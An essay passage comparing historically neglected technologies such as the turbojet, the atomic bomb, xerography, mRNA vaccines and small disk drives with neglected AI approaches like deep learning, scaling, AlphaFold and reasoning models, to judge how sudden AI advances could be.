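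American experts had dismissed jets even earlier. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the National Bureau of Standards calculated that a jet would burn at least four times as much fuel as a piston engine with a propeller, and he saw "no prospect whatsoever" of a practical use. *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a history of research at Langley, the main American aeronautics laboratory, attributes his mistake to his assumptions rather than his calculations. He assumed a top speed of 250 miles an hour and a turbine as heavy as the ones in factories.

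The speed matters because a jet wastes less energy as the aircraft gets closer to the speed of its own exhaust. The share of the jet's energy that pushes the aircraft forward is

2 ÷ (1 + exhaust speed ÷ aircraft speed)

If the exhaust leaves at 1,250 miles an hour, this share is 33 percent when the aircraft flies at 250 miles an hour and 57 percent when it flies at 500. Buckingham's conclusion was reasonable for the aeroplanes of 1923. But Langley's engineers still accepted it in the early 1930s and did not recheck it until 1939, when the fastest aircraft were approaching 500 miles an hour.

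The jet was also neglected partly out of habit. According to NASA's *Engines and Innovation* (2023), many experts expected progress to come from small improvements to the piston engine, and thought anything radical would appear in cars first. Whittle and Hans von Ohain, who independently invented a turbojet in Germany, had no background in car engines. Engine companies also had piston-engine profits to protect, but Langley, which had nothing to sell, missed the jet too. Negrel's *Missed Opportunities* (1989) attributes this partly to the strategy of Langley's parent agency, which was to get the most out of existing technology. Public research bodies can therefore neglect a method for much the same reasons as firms.

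Whittle's company, Power Jets, began in 1936 with the help of two former RAF pilots, who hoped to raise £50,000. *Power Jets a brief resumé* lists private payments of at most about £11,000 by January 1938. The investment bankers gave notice in March 1937 that they would invest no more than £5,000, and the engine first ran the next month. The Air Ministry signed its first contract in March 1938, for £5,000. By June the company had £1,200 left, and official secrecy made it hard to look for more. In June 1939, the ministry's director of scientific research watched a successful run. The ministry agreed to buy the engine and soon ordered an aircraft to fly one. Power Jets had 144 full-time staff by January 1941, and its engine first flew that May.

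Historians disagree about how badly the state treated Whittle. Russell, reviewing Hermione Giffard's *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, notes that British ministries gave him significant support. An article from Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers objects that Giffard gives too much credit to the government's own laboratory, which took up jet research only because Power Jets had spurred it on. The ministry's payments were small before the summer of 1939 and generous afterwards, which fits both accounts. Von Ohain had an easier time in Germany, where his backer was Ernst Heinkel, who made aircraft rather than engines. Von Ohain's jet flew in August 1939.

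The turbojet did not cause a large jump in speed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one jump worth more than ten years of progress between 1903 and 1976, and that came in 1956, when jets were already common. The official record rose from 469 miles an hour in April 1939, set with a piston engine, to 606 in November 1945, set with a jet. Before 1956 the record had been rising by about 16 miles an hour each year. At that rate the gain would have taken about eight and a half years instead of six and a half, so by this measure the jet put the record about two years ahead of trend.

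Even two years' progress mattered to pilots, who cared about being faster than the enemy. Germany's Me 262 was about 100 miles an hour faster than Allied fighters, equal to six years of progress at the old rate. Coar says these jets destroyed 32 of 36 bombers on one occasion in 1944. They did not change the outcome of the war, because Germany had too few of them, too late and with too little fuel. The engines were also poor. Russell reports that the main German engine needed an overhaul after 25 hours, compared with 150 for its British counterpart, and that about a third of the German engines made never entered service.

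Giffard attributes Germany's use of such engines to its failure to build better piston-engined aircraft. A jet engine took about 700 hours to manufacture, while a piston engine took up to 3,000. If she is right, the side losing with the old technology had the most to gain from an immature new one. An AI developer that has fallen behind in language models may be in a similar position.

An informed observer had some warning of the jet engine. Whittle's patent was public from 1932, and in 1935 leading aerodynamicists met in Rome to discuss flight at the speed of sound, which propeller-driven aircraft could never reach. The historian Edward Constant argued that this kind of knowledge led the inventors to the jet. According to NASA's history, the engine's simplicity attracted them instead. Either way, someone at the Rome conference could have known that the piston engine was approaching a limit,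 but not which engine would replace it.

American work on jet engines showed how hard it was to choose the right method, even with the incumbents kept out. In 1941 Vannevar Bush, who chaired the national aeronautics committee, set up a group to study jets and deliberately left out the makers of piston engines. The group backed a Langley design in which a piston engine drove a compressor, and Bush wrote that he could not "find any flaw in their arguments". The design never flew, and the armed forces cancelled it in 1943. The army had been secretly copying Whittle's engine since 1941, and Langley had heard only rumours of it.

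### The fission bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Ernest Rutherford, the most famous nuclear physicist of the time, had just dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine. Szilard did not know which element would work, and could not find anyone to fund a proper search. He applied for patents and asked the British government to keep them secret. The War Office saw no reason to, although the Admiralty later agreed. In December 1938 Szilard told the Admiralty that it could withdraw the patent. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them.

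Physicists stopped neglecting fission almost immediately, publishing about a hundred papers on it within a year, but funding came more slowly. In 1939 Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent radium for an experiment that showed splitting uranium releases the extra neutrons a chain reaction needs. The American government's first grant was $6,000. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, estimated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium. Others had imagined it would take tonnes of ordinary uranium. Their estimate was much too low, but it led governments to believe that a bomb could be built during the war. The US Army took charge in 1942, and the project cost about $2 billion.

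No firm would have paid to develop the atomic bomb step by step. Christiano's argument applies only if a worse version of a technology is nearly as valuable, but a bomb with half the necessary uranium does not explode. The Hiroshima bomb used most of the highly enriched uranium the United States had produced, so there was none to spare for a weaker prototype. DuPont, which built the plutonium factory, accepted a fee of one dollar.

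AI Impacts found that the resulting jump in explosive energy per unit of weight equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and released as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT. This mattered a great deal to air forces, since one aircraft could now do the work of hundreds. For the same energy, however, the first bombs were far more expensive than TNT. The three explosions of 1945 released as much energy as about 60,000 tonnes of TNT, so the project had spent more than $30,000 for the equivalent of each tonne. Later bombs were much cheaper because the factories already existed.

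Physicists in many countries could see that an atomic bomb might be possible, but they disagreed about how long it would take. The German army decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war and gave up control of the research. Some captured German physicists at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, ending a four-year American monopoly.

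### Xerography

Chester Carlson, who worked in the patent department of an electronics company, made the first xerographic copy in a rented room in New York in October 1938. He rubbed a coated metal plate to charge it with static electricity and shone light on it through a glass slide with writing on it. The charge drained away where light hit the plate, so powder stuck only where the writing had blocked the light. He then pressed the powder onto waxed paper.

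More than twenty companies, including IBM and General Electric, turned xerography down over the next few years. The image was crude, and offices already had carbon paper. In 1944 Battelle, a non-profit research institute in Ohio, agreed to work on it in return for most of any royalties. Haloid, a small maker of photographic paper, bought a licence a few years later. Its paper business was becoming less profitable, so it had little to lose. Between 1947 and 1960 Haloid spent about $75 million on xerography, roughly twice what it earned from its other business.

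The process had a practical use years before it became important. Haloid's first machine, in 1949, needed dozens of manual steps to make a copy, but printers bought it to make masters for offset presses. The first convenient office copier, the 914, appeared in 1959, 21 years after Carlson's experiment. Haloid had offered IBM a partnership, and IBM asked the consultants Arthur D. Little for advice. They reported that the machine had no future in ordinary offices, because it cost far more than existing copiers and a typical office made only 15 to 20 copies a day.

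Haloid solved the price problem by renting out the 914 for $95 a month and charging for each copy above the first 2,000. Users soon averaged about 2,000 copies a day. This hundredfold rise in use doesn't show that performance improved as much. The 914 made about seven copies a minute on ordinary paper, and people found many more uses for copies once they were easy to make. The consultants had good information about the technology and the existing market, but they went wrong because the demand did not exist yet.

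Haloid, now called Xerox, dominated the market until the 1970s. The basic patent expired at about the time the 914 appeared, but Xerox had many later patents and years of experience, and IBM did not sell a copier until 1970. This lead lasted longer than the American nuclear monopoly, although the method had been public since 1948. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how Xerox's managers later misjudged a newcomer themselves, underestimating the value of Canon's copiers, which were easier and cheaper to maintain.

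### Messenger RNA vaccines

Messenger RNA carries instructions that cells use to make proteins. A vaccine can use it to make the body produce a harmless piece of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. Researchers showed in 1990 that RNA injected into a mouse's muscle could make the mouse produce a protein. But RNA breaks down easily and provokes inflammation before it can do much good.

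Katalin Karikó worked on the problem at the University of Pennsylvania. She failed to win grants, and the university demoted her in 1995. She later worked with the immunologist Drew Weissman, who had public research money. In 2005 they showed that replacing one of RNA's building blocks with a slightly different one prevented most of the inflammation. Few people outside the field noticed. Reviewers and drug companies had reasons for doubt, since nobody had yet found a good way to get RNA into human cells and DNA seemed easier to handle.

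The neglect ended well before 2020. BioNTech started in 2008 and Moderna in 2010, and both licensed the discovery. The American military's research agency funded Moderna from 2013, and in 2018 Moderna raised about $600 million in the biggest stock-market launch by a biotechnology company up to then, though it still had no approved product. When Covid-19 came, the American government gave Moderna almost $1 billion for development, and BioNTech had help from the German government and the drug company Pfizer. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The previous record was about four years, for the mumps vaccine in the 1960s.

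Other methods produced vaccines almost as quickly as RNA did. Britain authorised the AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses a modified virus, four weeks after the first RNA vaccine, so most of the time saved came from money, urgency and overlapping trials. The time from sequencing a virus to first injecting a volunteer had also been falling for years. American government researchers took 20 months for SARS in 2003 and a little over three months for Zika in 2016. At that rate of improvement, they would have needed about 57 days in 2020, and Moderna's vaccine took 66.

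The RNA vaccines' clearest advantage was how well they worked. The two leading ones prevented about 95 percent of symptomatic cases in their trials, against about 70 percent for AstraZeneca's. CureVac, a German company older than Moderna and BioNTech, used RNA without Karikó and Weissman's change, and its vaccine prevented only 48 percent. The comparison is imperfect because CureVac used a lower dose and tested its vaccine against newer variants, but it still suggests that their neglected discovery was important.

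By 2019 investors knew which RNA companies were leading. A good forecaster might have expected a successful RNA vaccine within ten years, but could hardly have predicted that a pandemic would bring in the money for the final trials all at once.

### Disk drives and the test of Christensen's theory

The best-known theory of why good companies miss new technologies comes from a study of the disk drive industry. In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) collected data on every drive model introduced between 1975 and 1994. He found that new firms kept overtaking established ones by selling smaller drives, which at first were worse in almost every way that existing customers cared about. In 1981, for example, the new 5.25-inch drive compared badly with the 8-inch drives used in minicomputers, which were roughly the size of a desk.

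| Typical drive in 1981 | 8-inch | 5.25-inch |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Time to find data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |

Desktop computer makers bought the small drives because they were light and affordable. The drives' capacity then grew by about 50 percent a year, while the capacity a typical minicomputer needed grew by about 25 percent. At those rates, a drive with a sixth of the necessary capacity catches up in ten years. Performance improved without any sudden jump, and anyone with the sales catalogues could have predicted that the small drives would catch up.

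Established firms had the skill to make the small drives they missed. Seagate showed customers a working 3.5-inch drive in early 1985, but cancelled it because it held 20 megabytes and they wanted at least 40. Conner Peripherals started selling a similar drive in 1987, mostly to Compaq, a computer maker that had invested $30 million in Conner. By the time Seagate entered the market in 1988, other firms had sold nearly $750 million worth of 3.5-inch drives.

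Christensen also found that established firms led every change that gave their customers more of what they already wanted, even the very hard ones. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million on a new kind of recording head, and the few newcomers that tried it in their first products failed. This suggests that frontier labs would pursue even a radical new learning method if its early versions improved the products they already sell, but would be more likely to ignore one whose early versions were worse.

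Christensen argues that established companies fall behind because they listen too closely to their customers. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied the same industry with an economic model and put more weight on the replacement effect, established firms' reluctance to compete with their own products. He estimated that this effect explains at least 57 percent of the innovation gap between them and newcomers. The established firms were slower even though they could develop new drives more cheaply and had good reason to enter first.

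Disk drives may be unusual. In 2015 Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory on the 77 examples in Christensen's first two books on the subject, by asking at least one expert on each. They looked for four elements:

| Element of the theory | Cases that had it, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The products became better than customers needed | 17 |
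| Established firms could have responded but did not | 47 |
| Established firms lost substantial market share | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) cautions against reading the result of seven out of 77 as devastating. A case had to meet all four conditions, and the second ruled out 60 cases. If the conditions were independent, one would expect four or five cases to meet them all. The test is therefore strong evidence against the full theory as a general law, but weaker evidence against the simpler claim that established firms sometimes ignore a new technology and suffer for it.

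The fourth row may be the most useful for AI. Christensen chose these cases as examples of disruption, yet in 29 of them the established firms did not lose substantial market share. A 2015 article from the Robert H. Smith School of Business includes the complaint that he seems to have drawn his cases from incumbents that lost. If so, the share of all threatened companies that suffer such losses should be even lower. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, concluded that disruption of Christensen's kind happens, but rarely, and that established firms seldom ignore newcomers.

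King and Baatartogtokh also found that in at least 30 percent of the cases, newcomers won partly because there were so many of them. Suppose that one established firm and 19 startups each try a different idea, and each idea is equally likely to be the best. There is a 95 percent chance that one of the startups has the best idea, even if the established firm works hard and understands the market well. A neolab could beat the frontier labs in the same way, even if they hadn't neglected anything.

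### Rivals to silicon that lost

In the 1960s IBM began developing computer circuits based on the Josephson junction, a switch made from two superconductors with a very thin barrier between them. It could switch in a few trillionths of a second and used very little power, but only at about four degrees above absolute zero. IBM kept a large team on the project for more than a decade, with some money from the US National Security Agency. The team built working logic circuits but had trouble making fast, reliable memory chips. IBM stopped trying to build a computer from these circuits in 1983, because silicon would have eliminated most of the computer's advantage by the time it was ready.

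Electrons move several times faster in gallium arsenide than in silicon, and the American military paid for research into processors made from it. Seymour Cray, the most successful designer of supercomputers, chose it for the Cray-3, which ran at nearly 500 megahertz. His company delivered only one machine, in 1993, and went bankrupt in 1995. A year later, customers could buy an ordinary silicon processor that ran at 500 megahertz. Gallium arsenide was brittle, expensive and hard to make into large chips, while computer sales helped fund improvements in silicon.

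Both projects were competing with a technology that kept improving. If silicon doubles in speed every three years, it becomes ten times faster in ten years. A rival that starts with a tenfold advantage but needs ten years to reach the market will have no advantage when it arrives. To win, it has to start with a much larger advantage, reach the market sooner or keep improving faster than silicon. The turbojet succeeded partly because propellers were approaching a physical limit, whereas silicon was not yet near one.

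Christensen's own predictions include similar failures. He and a colleague warned disk-drive makers against ignoring the 1.8-inch drive, and by 1995 newcomers had 98 percent of that market. But larger drives continued to dominate, and manufacturers no longer make 1.8-inch drives. In 2003 he and his co-author Michael Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace X-rays and other radiation imaging. Instead, better X-ray scanners and magnetic resonance imaging left ultrasound with specialised uses such as prenatal care.

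Experts who pass over a new method are therefore often right. Nobody has a full list of rejected methods, so the cases in this section cannot show what fraction succeed, and looking only at Whittle, Carlson and Karikó could make rejection seem like a sign of promise. A method that loses its main contest can still be valuable, as gallium arsenide was when it became a standard material for the radio amplifiers in mobile phones.

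### What made some arrivals sudden

The times in this table run from the first working demonstration to the first major success. The bomb's time starts with the 1939 experiments on neutrons.

| Technology | Who passed it over, and why | Who paid early on | Time | Jump on a measure users valued | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbojet | Air Ministry, engine firms and Langley: materials, fuel use, habit | Bankers, an aircraft maker, then states | 7 years | Moderate: fighters about 6 years ahead | Published patent, later secrecy |
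| Fission bomb | War Office and most physicists: no known way to do it | Szilard's borrowed money, then states | 6 years | Huge in energy per weight, not clearly in cost | Public until 1940, then secret |
| Xerography | More than 20 companies: crude results, no visible demand | A non-profit and a small paper company | 21 years | Large in use, unclear in performance | Public for 11 years |
| RNA vaccines | Grant reviewers and drug firms: inflammation, delivery | Public grants, then investors and states | 30 years | Better protection, little gain in speed | Public, but timing unpredictable |
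| 3.5-inch drives | Seagate and others: existing customers did not want them | Startups and a computer maker | About 4 years | None | Visible in sales catalogues |
| Josephson and gallium arsenide computers | Few: both had strong backers | IBM, the US government, investors | Never | None | Public |

Neglect alone does not make progress sudden. Small disk drives improved gradually because each version had some buyers, even when most customers did not want it. Those sales funded further improvements, and rivals could watch the progress. The atomic bomb arrived suddenly because no weaker version was worth having and a government paid for the full-scale one before anyone had shown that it would work. Secrecy also hid its progress.

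RNA vaccines also went a long time without a useful product, but the companies raised money in public and other methods were close behind. Xerographic machines sold slowly for ten years, then very fast once one was convenient enough. In both cases a specialist could follow the technology and still badly misjudge when it would matter.

The size of an advance did not determine how long its leader stayed ahead. The atomic bomb gave the United States a four-year lead, while Xerox's much less dramatic improvement kept it ahead for more than ten years because its patents and experience were hard to copy. Britain and Germany both had jet fighters in service by the summer of 1944 because two inventors had independently found the same neglected idea.

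An AI method would most resemble the atomic bomb if its small versions did nothing anyone would pay for, its developer worked in secret, and somebody was ready to run it at full size based on theory or a few laboratory results. The bomb's backers first had to spend about three years building enormous factories, whereas a frontier lab already has its data centres.

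## Neglected approaches within AI

The AI industry grew out of a method that most computer scientists had given up on, and several of its biggest advances since have come from approaches that richer rivals had declined to pursue. Fairly good records show what each of these advances cost, how much it improved on the previous best score, and how long others took to copy it.

### Neural networks before 2012

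In the 1990s and 2000s, someone who wanted a program to recognise cats usually wrote down the features that distinguish cats from other animals and trained the program on those. A neural network has to find the features itself. Neural networks were already decades old, but training them took far too long on the computers of the time. *Rogue to vogue* (Hemmadi, 2023) describes how people who kept trying were received. A reviewer told Hugo Larochelle, then a doctoral student in Montreal, that his first paper on deep learning had interesting ideas, "But it's using neural networks, so no thank you".

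Much of the money that kept the field alive was Canadian. Geoffrey Hinton worked at the University of Toronto from 1987 with support from Canada's science research council and from CIFAR, a government-backed research organisation. In 2004 CIFAR promised C$2.5 million over five years for a programme led by Hinton, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun among its early members. The programme's first summer school had 28 participants, according to Sandusky (2024), *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*. Sandusky was writing for CIFAR, which has an interest in the story, but Hinton also credited Canadian research with setting off the AI revolution in *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*.

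So neural networks were an academic direction with very little money, and most of the field thought them a dead end. They had begun to beat older methods at speech recognition a little earlier, but the result that changed people's minds came in October 2012, in an annual contest to label photographs using 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses for each photograph and made an error if none was right. The best error rate had been 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012, Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network now known as AlexNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives its error rate as 16.4 percent, or 15.3 percent with extra training data. The runner-up scored 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner.

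In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network with 60 million parameters in about six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Hooker called this luck in having suitable hardware available the "hardware lottery".

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds that AlexNet, the standard example of a sudden breakthrough in AI, was a jump of only three to six years of progress, well short of the ten that the project counted as substantial. The size of the jump depends on how one measures improvement.

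| Measure | Gain from 2010 to 2011 | Gain from 2011 to 2012 | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of images wrong | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3 |
| Proportional cut in errors (logarithm) | 8.5% | 36% | 4 |
| Images labelled per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 |

In the first row, the gain of 9.4 points took one year but would have taken 3.9 years at the old rate, so it came about three years early. All three figures base the old rate on a single year's improvement, which is too little to establish a trend. The contest results can show that AlexNet was far ahead of its competitors, but not how unusual such a lead was.

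Rivals quickly copied the method. The 2013 ImageNet contest attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used the same kind of network as AlexNet. At least four teams beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4 percent, and the winner reached 11.7 percent. Google had already bought the three inventors' company in March 2013, reportedly for US$44 million, after bidding against Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind. The big companies had missed this direction for years, but they caught up in five months using a small fraction of their cash.

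### Scaling language models

Google's researchers published the Transformer in June 2017, and Google used it in its own products. Aidan Gomez, one of the inventors, told Hemmadi that by mid-2019 he could see plenty of applications inside the company, but "the tech just wasn't popping up everywhere like I expected". OpenAI bet that making the same design much bigger would be enough. It went from 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2, in February 2019, to 175 billion in GPT-3, in May 2020. GPT-3 had about ten times as many parameters as the largest earlier language model, which Microsoft had announced three months before.

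OpenAI was much poorer than the companies it overtook. It spent roughly $30 million in 2017, when DeepMind alone spent about $442 million. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 narrowed the gap, but Google's parent company was spending about $26 billion a year on research and development. Training GPT-3 probably cost a little over $10 million, according to an estimate in Axios' *Big companies widen lead in AI research* (2020), which is about what Google's parent spent on research and development every three and a half hours. Salaries and failed experiments would raise OpenAI's true cost, but it would still be very small relative to Google's budget.

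Google therefore had the money to train a much larger model but lacked confidence that it would work. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, recalls that many people, including its author, expected diminishing returns from such a large increase in size. One outside commentator thought that Google's main AI group was too practical to bet on size, and that DeepMind expected to have to reproduce the brain's abilities module by module. This is a guess about their motives, but it fits what the two groups built.

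The chips also existed already. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* estimates that the computing power of the largest training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, whereas the earlier trend would have given about ten doublings. By OpenAI's own figures, DeepMind had used about half as much computing power on a Go program in 2017 as OpenAI later used on GPT-3. This is an example of the overhang, because the industry could already afford runs of roughly this size but was using them for board games, and OpenAI then applied a similar amount of computing power to a method that made better use of it.

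Whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 departed from the trend depends on the measure. GPT-3 clearly did in number of parameters, but mostly not in prediction error. OpenAI expected this, because its researchers had already measured how error falls as models grow and wanted to see whether the same curve continued for another hundredfold. A commenter in the discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline than to Eliezer’s* compared scores on a standard text and put GPT-3 one or two years ahead of ordinary progress. Another commenter replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with that score. People were impressed that one model could translate, answer questions and write passable prose without separate training for each, and nobody had been plotting that. GPT-2 had shown hints of the same generality, but it was still far worse than simple specialised programs on most tasks, and it was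 behind on the measures buyers cared about in 2019.

Other labs took about a year to copy OpenAI's GPT-3, and at least one took less. A Huawei team announced a Chinese-language model of similar size in April 2021. DeepMind announced Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, in December 2021, but had finished training it a year earlier. Judging by the announcements, DeepMind was 19 months behind OpenAI, but the actual gap was seven months.

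This episode is still the closest the industry has come to a decisive advance. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several rivals had models as large as GPT-3, yet the small company that had bet on size became one of the two or three leading firms in AI. Its technical lead had been short, but it kept the reputation, customers and staff it had gathered while others were still deciding whether size mattered.

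### Game playing and protein folding

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued most over AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016. In their 2021 debate, Christiano tried to measure how large a jump it was, and his attempt shows how much such an estimate can depend on which version of a program one picks.

Go players measure differences in strength in stones, the number of extra moves a weaker player gets at the start. Go programs improved by roughly one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in late 2015 was four or five stones stronger than the best program of 2012, and about one of those stones came from more hardware. By this measure, AlphaGo was barely ahead of the long-term trend.

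Yudkowsky distrusted stones. He suspected that somebody had searched for the measure that made the past look predictable, and said the obvious choice was Elo, a rating calculated from the results of games. Christiano pointed out that the graph he was using dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. But when he switched to Elo, and to the much stronger AlphaGo Zero of 2017, the jump grew:

3,200 points above the 2012 program ÷ 200 points a year = 16 years of progress

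Those 16 years' worth of progress had taken five years, so the program was 11 years early. He reduced that figure to account for extra hardware and because games between versions of one program exaggerate differences. His best guess was about 10 years, up from the five or six he started with. On the most natural measure, then, the jump in Go was right at the threshold of what AI Impacts would call substantial.

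Both men can be right about the cause. Christiano's explanation, that a large lab had entered a small field, is a good one, but it also describes what happens when someone begins to invest in a neglected direction. Chess, by contrast, had seen serious competition among programmers for decades, and the data that AI Impacts collected show no jump equal to ten years of progress, although DeepMind's chess program never appeared on the Swedish rating list behind them. An earlier study by Grace, which *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes, found that better software had contributed between half as much and as much as better hardware in chess, Go and several other fields, through small steps that made progress fairly smooth. Grace thought her estimates were optimistic, because people tend to keep records for problems that are going well.

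Tencent's Go program was beating top professionals online within about a year of AlphaGo's victory. In May 2018, seven months after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero's method, Facebook released a free Go program that used much the same approach and played at a superhuman level.

Protein folding was a more valuable problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists wanted to predict the shape from the chain. Starting in 1994, they tested their programs every two years on proteins whose shapes were not yet public, scoring each prediction from 0 to 100. For the hardest proteins, the best team's typical score was about 40 or lower from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018. AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020, and its predictions for many proteins were close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements.

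How early AlphaFold 2 arrived depends on the rate of progress it is compared with. Compared with a decade of almost no progress, it was many years early, but the exact number is unreliable because it comes from dividing by a rate close to zero. Scores rose about 10 points a year from 2016 to 2018, and at that rate AlphaFold 2's further 28 points would have taken about three years instead of two, which makes it about one year early. I would put more weight on the first comparison, because DeepMind also produced the 2018 rise, so the second baseline includes part of the advance being measured.

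The goal itself was not neglected, since about a hundred research groups entered each round. But most were small academic teams, and none could put a large group of engineers on the problem for years. AlphaFold 2 took little computing by the standards of language models, the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips running for a few weeks. After seeing DeepMind's presentation of the results, an academic lab in Seattle built a program that came fairly close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy and published it in July 2021, less than eight months later. DeepMind released its own code the same week.

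### Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning

OpenAI, a frontier lab, found a neglected approach within the language-model paradigm it was already pursuing. On 12 September 2024 it released a preview of o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning before answering. Earlier models could reason in writing when asked. Labs had used reinforcement learning on language models for years, but mainly to make them polite and helpful, and until then had put most of their computing power into pretraining.

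OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users and did not publish the training method, but this delayed competitors very little. DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1 came out, and Google followed in December. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on mathematics and coding. DeepSeek made R1's parameters free to download and published a paper explaining how to train it. The method was simple, and knowing that it worked probably helped competitors more than any detail OpenAI had kept secret would have.

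DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training at $294,000, about as low as Anthropic's Dario Amodei had supposed. The underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, had also taken relatively little compute to train. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives its final training run as 2.788 million chip-hours, against 30.84 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

The only overall figure for the size of the gain is an estimate by Ho and Berg, cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Ho and Berg thought the move to reasoning models was worth about ten times as much pretraining compute, though the models cost a good deal more to run. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) quotes a growth rate of 4.5 times a year for the computing power of the largest training runs. At that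 rate, a tenfold gain equals about a year and a half of growth, or about eleven months if better algorithms were also tripling the value of each chip every year. Even if the whole gain had arrived on one day, it would have been a small jump by historical standards.

The rate of AI progress seems to have changed more than the level of capability. Epoch AI's general index of AI capability rose by about 8 points a year before the spring of 2024 and about 15 a year after it. The evaluation group METR found that the length of software tasks models can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019, and nearer every four months for recent models. Indices that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute published in 2026 also steepened. A Redwood Research writer credited reasoning and reinforcement learning with much of the faster progress, when most companies had not released a model built with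 much more computing power than GPT-4.

Epoch's best estimate for the break falls about five months before o1 came out. The date is uncertain by several months, and o1 was surely in development by then, but something else may have contributed. Whatever the cause, everyone's curve steepened at the same time. OpenAI discovered the method and kept it to itself for ten weeks.

These copying times are all for methods whose existence became public, usually through a paper and otherwise through a product that anyone could try. They provide little evidence of how long a frontier lab or one of today's neolabs could keep an idea secret if it used the idea only internally. Gopher stayed hidden for a year, which suggests that such secrecy could last quite a while.

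### Many small steps or a few large ones

Famous episodes may give a misleading picture if most progress comes from thousands of little-known improvements. Several studies have tried to measure this for language models.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much computing power it took to train a model to predict text at a fixed level of performance. The requirement halved about every eight months, with a 90 percent interval from 2 to 22 months. Over the whole period, that made training about 22,000 times more efficient. This progress looks like the steady accumulation of small ideas that we would expect from Christiano's argument.

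Gundlach and colleagues removed the improvements from a small modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most of the improvements cut the computing power needed by less than half. Together with the switch from the older LSTM network to the Transformer, the improvements made training only 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous estimates for better data and other changes the researchers had not tested, the total gain was below 100 times.

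The missing factor appeared when they trained networks of different sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 7.9 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. Extending the lines to the training runs of 2023 gave this breakdown:

| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
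| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the smaller improvements | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The second row is a correction that DeepMind published in 2022. An influential rule of thumb had led developers to build models too large for the amount of text they trained on.

Two changes account for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. This result is a long extrapolation from small experiments, in which the largest network had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. Nobody has spent years learning to train big LSTMs, as people have with Transformers. A modest error in the LSTM's slope would also change the 352 figure a great deal. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' total. But Anson Ho, who led the earlier study and wrote Epoch AI's *The least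 understood driver of AI progress*, has accepted the main criticism of his method.

That criticism explains how a single big idea can produce a smooth curve. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one on a single graphics card, but its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. At a thousand times the scale it is 8 times as efficient, and at a million times it is 64 times as efficient. If labs raise their spending a little every year, algorithms will appear to improve steadily for a decade, even though nobody has had a new idea since the first year. The Transformer's gains seem to have arrived gradually in this way. Gundlach and colleagues give a real example of the illusion. One later refinement is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, but it appears to bring gains of 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM.

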